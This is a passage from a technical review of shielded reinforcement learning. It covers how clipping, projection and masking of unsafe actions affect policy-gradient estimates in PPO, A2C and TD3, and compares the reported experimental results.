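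How much this helps depends on the baseline. With no baseline, the variance of a single-sample estimate in the example falls from 2.06 to 1.33, or 35 percent. With the exact baseline, it falls only from 0.77 to 0.74, because the clipped samples then have small advantages, so their scores contribute less to the variance.

In longer tasks, however, the return also contains noise from later steps, which no baseline for the current state can remove. The usual update multiplies the variance of that noise by the mean squared score, which is 4 in the example wherever the policy's mean lies. When the policy's mean is 2, the shield clips 98 percent of proposed actions, and the clipped action policy gradient reduces this factor to about 0.53.

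The method changes only the log-probability, as shown above. In PPO, this change applies to both the numerator and the denominator of the importance ratio. If an update moves the mean from 1 to 1.1, the usual ratio is 0.98 for a proposal of 1.0 and 1.46 for a proposal of 2.0, although the shield executes the same action for both. With the new log-probability, both have a ratio of 1.16, the factor by which the executed action has become more likely. PPO's clipping then depends on how the probability of the executed action changes.

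The bounds can depend on the state, so the method also works with a shield that computes a new safe interval at every step. Fujita and Maeda treat each action component separately, which requires the policy to sample the components independently.

If an intervention penalty grows with the distance between the proposed action and the bound, proposals of 1.1 and 2.5 no longer earn the same reward, and averaging their scores would bias the gradient. Fujita and Maeda therefore split the action value into the immediate reward, including the penalty, and the value of later steps. They multiply the first by the ordinary score and the second by the averaged score.

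### Experiments with clipped actions

Fujita and Maeda first tested the method on a one-step problem in which the best action is zero and the reward falls with distance from it. They held the policy fixed and estimated the gradient 10,000 times from batches of five samples. The new estimates had less variance and no visible bias. The improvement was smaller when the policy's variance was 0.1, because few proposed actions then fell outside the bounds. In training, the method learned faster with small batches, but with batches of 100 the old and new methods' learning curves were hard to tell apart.

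They then trained PPO and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy, on ten simulated robotics tasks. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, far more than most experiments in this field use. The table shows some of the PPO results as the average return over all of training, so fast learning counts as well as the final result.

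| Task | Training steps | Usual update | Clipped action policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 1,145 | 1,220 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 2,061 | 2,186 |
| Swimmer | 1 million | 82 | 93 |
| Ant | 1 million | −33 | 57 |
| Humanoid | 10 million | 3,107 | 3,650 |
| HumanoidStandup | 10 million | 105,289 | 101,826 |

After a million steps, the new estimator significantly improved PPO on seven of the ten tasks and TRPO on four, according to the reported p-values. (The paper's text gives three for PPO and seven for TRPO, which doesn't match its table.) The HalfCheetah difference could easily be due to chance. On HumanoidStandup, PPO did better with the new estimator in the short training run but slightly worse in the long one.

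Fujita and Maeda suggest that PPO gained more than TRPO because noise affects it more: PPO updates on 64 actions at a time, while TRPO uses 5,000. Both estimators are unbiased, so these gains measure the benefit of removing noise. The experiments did not include an executed-action update.

*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compares all three options. It describes updating on the unclipped action as needlessly noisy and updating on the clipped action as off-policy. It also extends the variance result to any fixed rule that turns proposals into executed actions, and for clipping it drops the assumption that action components are independent. The general method is to use the log-probability of the executed action under the executed policy.

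Eisenach and colleagues apply their estimator to a game in which the agent chooses a direction. The agent samples a point from a Gaussian, and the game uses only the direction from the origin to that point, so (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same effect. The probability density of a direction includes an integral over all distances, which a short recursion computes in time proportional to the number of dimensions. The estimator did substantially better than the standard policy gradient on a commercial battle game and a navigation task. The researchers note that it can replace the usual estimator in PPO without other changes.

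### Policies that never leave the bounds

A policy can also avoid clipping by sampling from a distribution that stays within the bounds. *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chou, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) uses the Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters. After rescaling to the permitted range, every proposed action can be executed, so there is only one action to record. With TRPO and the off-policy method ACER, the Beta policy learned significantly faster than a Gaussian and scored higher. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) uses the Beta distribution with PPO.

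In the calculation above, the proposed-action update gave the exact gradient of a clipped Gaussian. But Chou and colleagues say that bounded actions introduce a bias with a Gaussian policy, and they call the Beta policy "bias-free". Eisenach and colleagues explain that whether clipping adds bias depends on how the algorithm models the action values. A model that assigns different values to proposals of 1.1 and 2.5 is wrong, because both are clipped to the same action, and its errors enter the gradient. Full returns do not have this problem, because they measure what happened after the executed action.

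In *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, Lee, Kim and colleagues use "bias" in another sense. Their "boundary action bias" is the tendency of a clipped Gaussian to execute extreme actions too often, whatever the task. They found that PPO's mean on HalfCheetah can drift to a magnitude of 3 to 5, although the bound is 1. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 3 proposals in 100,000 would fall below an upper bound of 1, so the agent would hardly ever try a moderate action, even if its gradient estimates were unbiased.

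They observe that the clipped action policy gradient leaves the share of boundary actions about the same, and they question whether it solves the problem. The method was designed to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, so this result isn't evidence against it, but it does mean a correct gradient doesn't guarantee good exploration.

Sampling only within the bounds is a disadvantage when the best action lies on one of them, as in the one-step example. A clipped Gaussian can execute the boundary action 98 percent of the time by moving its mean to 2, but a Beta policy has to become almost deterministic to stay that close to the boundary. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with a truncated Gaussian, which cuts off the tails and rescales the rest. It used boundary actions much less often, sometimes too rarely to perform well, so they reduce its spread as its center approaches a bound.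 The adjusted version generally outperformed the ordinary Gaussian in their tests.

For a shield, these distributions amount to masking, and they don't directly fit a safe set with a more complicated shape.

### Deterministic policies and the correction matrix

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, work out the gradient for general safe sets. They describe the safe set by a list of constraints $g(s, b) \leq 0$, and the shield solves a small optimization problem at every step:

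$$f(s, a) = \arg\min_b \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert b - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s, b) \leq 0$$

The analysis begins with deterministic policies, where the network outputs a single action $\pi_\theta(s)$ instead of a distribution. PPO doesn't use such policies, but the effect of a projection on the gradient is easy to see with them. Because there is no log-probability to differentiate, the algorithm learns how the advantage changes with the action and uses the chain rule to find how to change the parameters.

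With a projection in between, the chain rule has an extra factor, because moving the proposal doesn't move the executed action by the same amount. With $b = f(s, \pi_\theta(s))$, the correct gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_b A(s, b)\big], \qquad M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top$$

Here $A$ is the advantage function of the projected policy. The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which the executed action can still move along the boundary. The matrix $H$ accounts for the boundary's curvature. If the proposal is strictly inside the safe set, $M$ is the identity matrix and has no effect. If the constraints hold the executed action at a corner, $M$ is zero.

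For a polytope, a shape with flat sides, $H$ is the identity and the correction simplifies to

$$M = N N^\top$$

Suppose an action has two components, and the shield requires $b_1 + b_2 \leq 1$. The policy proposes (1, 1), so the shield executes (0.5, 0.5). The executed action can move only along the line, in the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

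If the advantage rises by 3 per unit of the first component and by 1 per unit of the second, the corrected gradient is $(1, -1)$. Under the limit, one component can increase only if the other decreases, so the agent should increase the first and decrease the second. Without $M$, the gradient would be $(3, 1)$, which increases both.

A curved boundary adds a scaling factor. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 2 units from the center, a small sideways change in the proposal moves the executed action half as far. Here $H$ is twice the identity, and $M = \tfrac{1}{2} N N^\top$.

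Gros and colleagues show that omitting $M$ generally biases the gradient, though the omission can look harmless in a single state. In the polytope example, a small step along $(3, 1)$ improves the return as much as one along $(1, -1)$, because the projection cancels the component of $(3, 1)$ that points out of the safe set.

Leaving out $M$ causes harm when states share parameters. Suppose one parameter sets the action in two equally common states. In the first, the shield holds the action at its upper bound, where a higher action would increase the advantage at a rate of 2. In the second, there is no bound, and a higher action would reduce the advantage at a rate of 1. Changing the parameter changes the executed action only in the second state, so the true gradient is $0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot (-1) = -0.5$. Without $M$, the estimate is $0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot (-1) = 0.5$, which has the wrong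 sign. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so this error can occur wherever the shield is active.

The matrix makes the gradient correct, but it also removes every direction that leads out of the safe set, so a policy outside the set can get stuck there.

The derivation requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, so that no constraint merely repeats another. It also requires the solution to satisfy a second-order condition that makes it a strict local minimum. The derivative doesn't exist for a proposal exactly on the boundary, but Gros and colleagues argue that such states have probability zero and don't affect the average.

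### Stochastic policies and the probability on the boundary

A stochastic policy such as PPO's samples an action, and the shield then projects it onto the safe set. To use the executed policy's log-probability, as the clipped action policy gradient does, the algorithm would need the distribution of the projected actions.

That distribution puts positive probability on the boundary of the safe set. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, the shield maps (2, 0), (3, 0) and every other point further out on the same ray to (1, 0). All the probability from outside the disc lands on its edge, which has no area, so an ordinary density over the plane would have to be infinite there. If the safe set is a polytope, the shield maps a whole wedge of proposed actions to a single corner, so that point has positive probability.

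Gros and colleagues conclude that the score of the projected policy is hard to define. Eisenach and colleagues show that one can define it by measuring probability on the boundary separately from probability inside the safe set. The remaining obstacle is computing it. If the safe set is an interval, the probability beyond a bound is a standard function. The same approach works for a single flat constraint if the policy is a Gaussian with equal noise in all directions, because only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters. But for a general safe set, each boundary point requires an integral over all the proposals projected onto it, and Markgraf and colleagues note that this integral usually has no closed formula.

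Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient doesn't require that distribution:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s, b)\big], \qquad b = f(s, a)$$

The algorithm must evaluate the score at the proposed action $a$, not at its projection, and the advantage at the executed action $b$ under the projected policy. In the clipped Gaussian example, this is the proposed-action update, which gave 0.50.

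Their proof replaces the hard projection with a smooth one and then removes the smoothing:

1. They add a barrier to the optimization problem, a term $-\tau \sum_i \log(-g_i(s, b))$ that becomes infinite at the boundary. The executed action then always stays strictly inside the safe set. For an upper bound of 1 and $\tau = 0.01$, proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 lead to executed actions of 0.900, 0.981 and 0.990.
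2. Different proposals now lead to different executed actions, so the executed policy has an ordinary density. It equals the density of the original proposal times a factor for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around it.
3. This factor doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the score, as it did for the ray mask. The score of the executed action under the smoothed policy therefore equals the score of the proposal under the original policy.
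4. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the smooth projection approaches the hard one, and the formula carries over.

The proof uses the same technical conditions as the deterministic case. Gros and colleagues need these conditions for their barrier construction, but the formula holds more widely. A fixed shield can be treated as part of the environment, even with continuous actions, and this argument requires neither smooth constraints nor a nearest safe action. A shield that violates the conditions therefore doesn't necessarily bias a proposed-action update.

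Gros and colleagues extend the result to shields based on model predictive control, the kind of planning that the quadrotor's filter used. Such a shield may weigh staying close to the proposed action against other goals, such as reducing the cost of the planned steps. The formula still holds if those goals don't depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. If the planner also imitates the current policy in later steps, the shield changes with $\theta$, and the method needs more elaborate corrections.

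The paper's simulation illustrates the case where the shield is a planner. The state is a point in the plane that rotates by 20 degrees per step, with some random noise, and must stay within a circle of radius 1. The shield plans ten steps ahead with a deliberately inaccurate model, in which the point rotates by 25 degrees and drifts outward by 10 percent per step. It keeps a growing safety margin around the planned path to allow for errors. The policy is a linear controller with Gaussian noise, and each gradient estimate uses 30 batches of 20 steps.

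Gros and colleagues track the controller's parameters, trajectories and performance during learning. They do not repeat the task with the score of the executed action, so the simulation demonstrates the method without measuring how much the correct pairing matters, and the case for the formula rests on the proof. The simulation also uses a simple actor-critic method, not PPO.

### What the critic has to estimate

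The formula requires the critic to estimate the advantage under the projected policy, so the critic has to learn from data collected with the shield on. Its other requirements depend on whether it takes an action as input.

PPO's critic learns state values, and generalized advantage estimation doesn't take actions as input either, so the advantage estimate reflects the executed action. A standard PPO implementation therefore avoids bias from the projection if it stores the proposed action and its log-probability and applies the shield afterwards. Fujita and Maeda describe this as the usual practice for clipped actions, where implementations clip the action but compute the update as if they had not.

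Like PPO, the simpler on-policy algorithm Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) learns state values. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm uses generalized advantage estimation, it makes the same updates whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Their term-by-term comparison shows that the two update rules could differ only in the action inside the advantage estimate, which the estimator doesn't use.

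A critic that learns action values needs more care. There are two consistent ways to train it:

- It can take executed actions as input. The algorithm then has to project each proposal before asking for its value, including the next action in the target that the critic learns from.
- It can take proposed actions as input and learn the shield's effect from the data. Ideally, it then gives the same value to all proposals that the shield maps to the same action.

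A critic trained only on executed actions can misjudge unsafe proposals, because it has never seen them and must extrapolate. In the clipped Gaussian example, such a critic would learn that the reward equals the action for every action up to 1. It might then predict a reward of 2 for a proposal of 2, when the actual reward is 1. If it extended the line to every proposal above 1, the update would average 1.0, twice the true gradient, even with the correct score.

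The critic's state values can also be wrong if it was trained without a shield. With $\lambda$ below 1, the gradient then stays biased until the critic has adapted to the shield.

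## The shield as part of the environment or part of the policy

At each training step with a projection shield, the policy proposes an action, the shield replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action, and the environment produces a reward and a next state. The shield can be treated as part of the environment, in which case the agent learns a policy over proposed actions (*safe-environment RL*), or as part of the policy, in which case the agent learns a policy over executed actions (*safe-policy RL*).

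Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the shield as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. The choice matters a good deal for algorithms with deterministic policies. It makes no difference for A2C and seems to make none for ordinary PPO.

### Two decision problems

Safe-environment RL builds the projection $f$ into the transition probabilities and the reward:

$$P^{SE}(s' \mid s, a) = P\big(s' \mid s, f(s,a)\big), \qquad r^{SE}(s,a) = r\big(s, f(s,a)\big)$$

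The agent may propose any action $a$, safe or not, and its action value $Q^{SE}(s,a)$ is the expected return after proposing $a$. Safe-policy RL keeps the original transitions and rewards but allows only safe actions. Its policy is the executed policy $\mu$, and $Q^{SP}(s,b)$ is the expected return after executing the safe action $b$.

| | Safe-environment RL | Safe-policy RL |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\pi_\theta$, over proposed actions | $\mu$, over executed actions |
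| Gradient, stochastic policy | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^{SE}(s,a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^{SP}(s,b)]$ |
| Gradient, deterministic policy | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q^{SE}(s,a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a f(s,a)\, \nabla_b Q^{SP}(s,b)]$ |

For stochastic policies, both columns use the score of the proposed action. In the right column, this gives the unbiased estimator of Gros and colleagues, which does not require the executed policy's density.

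The definitions also link the two action values. Proposing $a$ has the same consequences as executing $f(s,a)$, so $Q^{SE}(s,a) = Q^{SP}(s, f(s,a))$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives

$$\nabla_a Q^{SE}(s,a) = \nabla_a f(s,a)\, \nabla_b Q^{SP}(s,b)$$

So if both critics were exact, the two deterministic gradients would also be equal wherever the projection is differentiable. Any difference in training must come from errors in the learned critics.

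### The same optimal value

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value function is the same in both problems. They assume that the safe set is convex, that every state under consideration has at least one safe action, and that the shield does not change proposed actions that are already safe.

The proof has two steps. First, with the same network parameters, both treatments produce the same executed actions with the same probabilities, and therefore the same rewards, next states and values. Second, the agent in safe-environment RL can copy any safe policy by proposing the actions that policy executes, since the shield lets them through. No safe policy can therefore earn a higher return than the best policy over proposals.

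The theorem applies to optimal policies, and Markgraf and colleagues concede that it offers little practical guidance for continuous problems, where training rarely finds one. The optimal policies can also differ between the two approaches. If the best safe action is 1, the upper bound of the safe range, an agent in safe-environment RL can propose 1, 1.5 or 3 with the same result.

Errors in the shield affect both treatments. Suppose the shield in the three-action problem also wrongly rejected $a$ and executed $b$ every time. The optimal value would then be 1 under either treatment, although the best safe policy earns 2.

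*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also treats the shield as part of the environment, but rules out this kind of loss by requiring a "perfect" shield, one that allows every action after which the system can stay safe forever. The shield may replace any other action with any safe one, not only the nearest. Training has to start in a state from which safety is possible, and the shield's rule must not change over time. Under these conditions, if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the shielded environment, running that policy through the same shield gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best achieved by any policy that never fails. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also keeps its convergence guarantee in the shielded environment.

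Perfect shields are hard to build. The exact method the paper mentions does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. The paper's test tasks had more than 40 observations, so the experiments used learned approximations. One of the two shields still let some violations through.

### Why A2C makes identical updates

Markgraf and colleagues' lemma that A2C makes the same updates under both treatments covers the whole of training. If both versions start from the same parameters, they end up with the same policy and the same critic. The reason becomes clear from following one batch, with the same random numbers in both versions:

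1. Both versions sample the same proposals, and the shield turns them into the same executed actions. The rewards and the next states are therefore the same.
2. Generalized advantage estimation uses only these rewards and states, so both versions compute the same advantages.
3. Both versions multiply this estimate by the score of the proposed action.
4. The critic learns from the same states and rewards, so it changes in the same way.

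The next batch then starts from equal parameters again.

Step 3 relies on a choice of log-probability that safe-policy RL doesn't require. If an implementation used the executed policy's log-probability instead, as the clipped action policy gradient does, the updates would agree only on average. Step 2 fails if the critic takes actions as input.

The experiments match the lemma exactly. On a pendulum task, plain A2C averaged a return of −177.09 and 170.03 interventions per episode under both treatments. The two treatments also gave identical results on each of the other three tasks.

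### Does the argument extend to PPO?

Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO because modifying it would require long, separate derivations. The following extension is an inference from PPO's formulas, not one of their theorems.

PPO needs no new argument if it makes only a single update on the whole batch. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) show in *A2C is a special case of PPO* that its gradient is then the same as A2C's. The policy has not changed since the batch was collected, so every importance ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. When they also matched the remaining settings, such as the optimizer and the number of steps per batch, both algorithms produced exactly the same network in a test with 3,000 steps of pole balancing.

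PPO normally makes several passes over the data, and the probability ratio moves away from 1. The ratio moves by the same amount in both versions, because each stores the proposed action with its old log-probability and later recomputes the log-probability of that same action. The advantages are also the same, so PPO's clipped objective is the same function of $\theta$ in both versions and has the same gradient. If both versions go through the data in the same order, their networks stay identical through all the passes.

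The pseudocode of Huang and colleagues also normalizes the advantages, clips the critic's loss and adds an entropy bonus. None of these smaller additions to PPO uses the executed action, so they don't change the conclusion.

The two versions would differ if the safe-policy version computed its ratio from the executed policy. As the three-action problem showed, moving probability from $b$ to $c$ changes the ratios of the proposals but not those of the executed policy, so the two versions could clip different samples. The entropy bonus also depends on which policy is used. If it is computed from the proposals, it rewards the agent for spreading probability over $b$ and $c$, even though $b$ is executed either way.

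The argument also assumes that the agent's proposal affects what happens during an override. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPO to a case where the proposal has no effect, because a recovery controller takes over whenever a robot leaves a safe region, and it drops those steps from the policy gradient. With a projection shield, the overridden steps have to stay in the gradient, because a different proposal could have led to a different executed action.

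### Action aliasing

When the shield projects different proposed actions to the same safe action, they all have the same consequences, however far from safe each one was. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

A one-step task makes the problem visible. The upper bound is 1, the reward is $-(b - 0.5)^2$, and a deterministic policy currently proposes 2. The shield executes 1 for a reward of −0.25, while the best action, 0.5, would earn 0. Both treatments are stuck, for different reasons:

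- In safe-environment RL, an exact critic gives every proposal above 1 the same value. Its slope at 2 is zero, so the policy gets no hint to propose less. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic".
- In safe-policy RL, the critic looks at the executed action, where the slope is −1 and correctly favors a smaller action. But the gradient then has to pass through the projection, whose derivative is zero above the bound, and the product is zero again.

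When the action has several components, the derivative of the projection is the correction matrix of Gros and colleagues. For an unsafe proposal, this matrix is *rank-deficient*, meaning it maps some directions to zero, including the one that leads back to the safe set.

The gradient is unbiased in both versions here, because a small change to a proposal of 2 does not affect the return. The problem is that a larger change would affect it, and a gradient reflects only small changes.

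In safe-environment RL, an imperfect critic can help the policy. A neural network tends to smooth out the kink at the bound, which leaves some slope on the unsafe side that the policy may follow back toward the safe side. Safe-policy RL lacks this benefit because the derivative of the projection is computed exactly. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to harm safe-policy RL more.

A2C and PPO don't differentiate through the projection, and their critics take no actions as input. They therefore never meet the rank-deficient matrix, but they do meet the flat stretch, because all aliased proposals lead to the same outcome and earn the same advantage. Random sampling softens the problem. As long as some proposals fall inside the safe set, the agent finds out that they earn more. If the policy in the example is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the exact gradient for its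 mean is:

| Mean of the policy | Proposals the shield overrides | Gradient, no penalty | Gradient, penalty with $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 97.7% | −0.014 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 99.997% | −0.00002 | −0.40 |

Without a penalty, the gradient always points in the right direction, but it is nearly zero where correcting the policy matters most. When the policy's mean is 3, so few proposals provide information about better actions that the noise in a normal batch would hide their effect.

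### What an intervention penalty changes

The last column of the table adds the usual remedy in safe-environment RL, the squared-distance penalty that the drone experiments also used:

$$r'(s,a) = r\big(s, f(s,a)\big) - w\,\lVert a - f(s,a) \rVert^2$$

Aliased proposals now receive different rewards, and the pull back toward the safe set grows with the distance. A fixed deduction for each intervention doesn't grow this way. At a mean of 3, a deduction of 1 would add only 0.0003 to the size of the gradient, because almost every proposal would trigger it and lose the same amount. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones. The squared penalty, however, barely penalizes very small corrections.

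The penalty also looks ahead. It is part of the reward, so the new action value is the old one minus the expected discounted sum of all later penalties:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q^{SE}(s,a) - Q^{pen}(s,a)$$

The policy gradient splits in the same way, into the task's gradient and a second term that steers the agent away from actions that lead to later interventions. The sum of the two terms is an unbiased gradient of a changed objective.

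How much the penalty lowers the best achievable return depends on which policies the agent can learn. If the agent could learn any policy, the penalty wouldn't lower that return, because the agent could always propose the safe action that the shield would have executed anyway and earn the same reward without a penalty. The penalty would then only break the tie between proposing 1, 1.5 and 3.

A Gaussian policy can't avoid the penalty so easily, because its noise keeps producing actions beyond the boundary. In the clipped Gaussian example, the reward is the executed action and the bound is 1. Without a penalty, the best mean is as high as possible, and the return approaches 1. With the standard deviation fixed at 0.5, a penalty with $w = 0.1$ moves the best mean to about 1.58, which still gives a task return of 0.97. With $w = 2$, the best mean is 0.89 and the return falls to 0.74, so the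 mean stays below the boundary even though an action at the boundary earns the highest reward. The agent could move its mean closer by reducing its noise, but then it would explore less.

### Remedies in safe-policy RL

In safe-policy RL, adding the penalty to the reward doesn't help a deterministic policy. The critic takes only the executed action as input, so its estimate can't depend on which proposal caused the penalty. Even if it could, the projection's derivative would zero out the gradient in the missing direction. The two remedies that Markgraf and colleagues test bypass the projection.

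The *per-sample loss* adds the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. For a Gaussian policy it uses the mean $m$:

$$L_{PSL} = w\,\lVert m(s) - f(s, m(s)) \rVert^2$$

It depends only on the current step, so it doesn't account for interventions that an action leads to later. It also has no effect inside the safe set, where the distance is zero. It therefore can't pull a policy into the interior, but it also doesn't push the mean away from the boundary. In the clipped Gaussian example with $w = 2$, the best mean is 1.10 and the task return is 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the reward penalty.

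For a convex safe set, the gradient of this loss with respect to the mean is $2w\,(m - f(s,m))$, so PPO or A2C could use it without differentiating through the projection. The implementation would only have to project the mean as well as the sampled action, and project the mean again on each pass as it changes.

Markgraf and colleagues' own proposal is the *penalty critic*, a second critic that takes the proposed action as input and learns the expected sum of future penalties, $Q^{pen}$. Its target at each step is the current penalty plus the discounted estimate for the next state and proposal. The policy follows the safe-policy gradient minus the gradient of $Q^{pen}$, and the second term doesn't pass through the projection. Like the reward penalty, the penalty critic accounts for later interventions and can move proposals into the interior. For A2C the two methods are equivalent, by the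 same reasoning as in the lemma.

### Experiments with a deterministic policy

Markgraf and colleagues tested everything on four simulated tasks. Two are balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. In the third, the seeker task, a point-shaped robot has to reach a goal quickly while avoiding three obstacles, at least one of which always lies in its way. In the fourth, an energy management task, the agent runs a building's battery and heat pump and has to keep the temperature near a set value at low cost.

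They trained A2C as the stochastic algorithm and TD3 as the deterministic one. TD3 is off-policy and improves its policy by following the gradient of a learned action-value function. They did seven training runs for each setting, tested each run on ten random seeds, and tried each remedy with weights $w$ of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They tuned the other hyperparameters on agents without a shield and then kept them fixed.

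The table shows TD3's average returns from the paper's full results, using the best of the four weights for each remedy. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better.

| Task | Safe environment | With penalty | Safe policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
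| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, safe-policy RL did clearly worse than safe-environment RL on every task except the pendulum, mainly because several of its runs failed to converge. This fits the prediction that aliasing does more damage when the gradient passes through the projection. Both remedies improved safe-policy RL on all four tasks. In safe-environment RL, the penalty helped noticeably only on the quadrotor. On the pendulum and in energy management, even the best penalty weight lowered the average return.

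Choosing the best of four weights after the fact makes the remedies look better than they are. The results also vary widely, with standard deviations of 5 to 23 points in most cells. In a statistical test, at least one of the improved safe-policy versions was always on par with or better than the penalized safe-environment version. With seven runs per setting, "on par" can also mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

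The best remedy depended on whether the best safe actions were inside the safe set or on its boundary. In the balancing task, the agent gains nothing by going near the limits, so the penalty critic's ability to reach the interior helped. In the seeker task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe actions are usually on the boundary, and the per-sample loss did better.

Differentiating through the projection slows training considerably. Over 10,000 training steps, safe-policy TD3 took about 3.6 times as long as safe-environment TD3 on the seeker task, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and 12 times as long on the other two tasks. The seeker's shield needs the least computation because it only checks whether one action lies in a given set, while the other three must check that a whole set of possible next states fits inside a safe region. The reward penalty in safe-environment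 RL added no measurable time.

### Experiments with A2C

For A2C, the choice of treatment drops out, and only the remedy matters. The table shows the average returns without a penalty and with each weight:

| Task | No penalty | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177 | −33 | −25 | −114 | −156 |
| Quadrotor | −66 | −50 | −53 | −50 | −52 |
| Seeker | −19 | −22 | −41 | −50 | −56 |
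| Energy management | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

These returns apparently exclude the penalty, because the penalty critic does not change the reward, yet its returns are identical to the reward penalty's on the first three tasks.

On the pendulum, plain A2C depended on the shield almost constantly. A small penalty cut the interventions from 170 per episode to about one and removed most of the loss. Larger weights undid much of this gain, probably because of their scale: the agent was then learning almost entirely about the penalty. A correction of 4, half the largest permitted torque, reduces the reward by 1.6 at $w = 0.1$ and by 32 at $w = 2$, whereas being a radian away from upright reduces it by only about 1.

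The per-sample loss worked at every weight on this task, with returns between −7 and −8. It doesn't change the reward, so a large weight doesn't distort the advantages or the critic's targets. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that penalties usually do better than the per-sample loss for A2C, which is true on the quadrotor but not for these pendulum averages. The penalized runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 41 at the best weight, so a few failed runs may explain much of the gap between the two methods.

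The energy-management figures need caution. The published table lists different results for the penalty and the penalty critic, although the two should be identical for A2C, and its per-sample loss column repeats the TD3 numbers. The improvement from the penalty is also less than one point, far smaller than the spread between runs.

In the seeker task, the penalty lowered the return at every weight. At $w = 0.1$ the drop is small compared with a standard deviation of 20, but the drop is clear from $w = 0.5$ on. Markgraf and colleagues point to the conflict between safety and speed in this task, and to how well plain A2C was already doing. The clipped Gaussian shows one way such a conflict can lower the return. When the best action is on the boundary, a penalty on noisy proposals drives the policy away from it.

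That can't be the whole explanation, because the penalized agents did not avoid the shield. Interventions rose from 57 per episode without a penalty to 97 at $w = 0.5$ and exactly 100 at the two highest weights, apparently every step of every test episode. Perhaps many of the corrections were small, which a squared penalty hardly punishes, but the study doesn't report their size. The per-sample loss also lowered the return in this task at every weight, from −25 at $w = 0.1$ to −41 at $w = 2$.

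Like A2C, PPO uses the penalty through the rewards that enter its advantages, so it faces the same conflict. A weight that suits one task may not suit another, because the squared distance depends on the units of the action and the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the reward. In the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, for example, the policy trained with PPO still flew well under its filter with a weight of 100.

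## Replacement, projection and masking compared on the same tasks

The experiments described so far used different tasks and safety checks, so we can't compare their scores to tell which kind of shield suits PPO best. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on the same two tasks with the same safety check. They also varied what the learner records after an override, and for PPO this often mattered more than the choice of shield.

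### The benchmark

In the first task, the agent applies a torque to keep a pendulum upright. In the second, it keeps a quadrotor hovering at a fixed point while random disturbances push it. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables and two controls.

All the shields rely on a *robust control invariant set*. From any state in this set, some action keeps the system inside it under any disturbance within known bounds. To check an action, the shield computes every state the system could reach in the next time step and accepts the action only if all of them lie in the set. An agent that starts inside the set therefore never leaves it, and no shielded agent violated the safety rules during or after training.

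The benchmark includes projection, masking, and replacement with either a random safe action or one from a failsafe controller. For continuous actions, masking shrinks the whole action range to a box of safe actions with the same center.

PPO was the only on-policy algorithm tested, in a continuous-action and a discrete-action version. The off-policy algorithms were TD3 and SAC for continuous actions and the deep Q-network (DQN) for discrete ones. With ten random seeds per setting, there were about 1,200 training runs. Each run lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

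The two main measures are average reward and intervention rate, which is the share of steps on which the shield changed the action. For masking, the intervention rate instead compares the size of the safe action set during an episode with its size at the target state, so it can't be compared with the rates for replacement and projection.

### What the learner records

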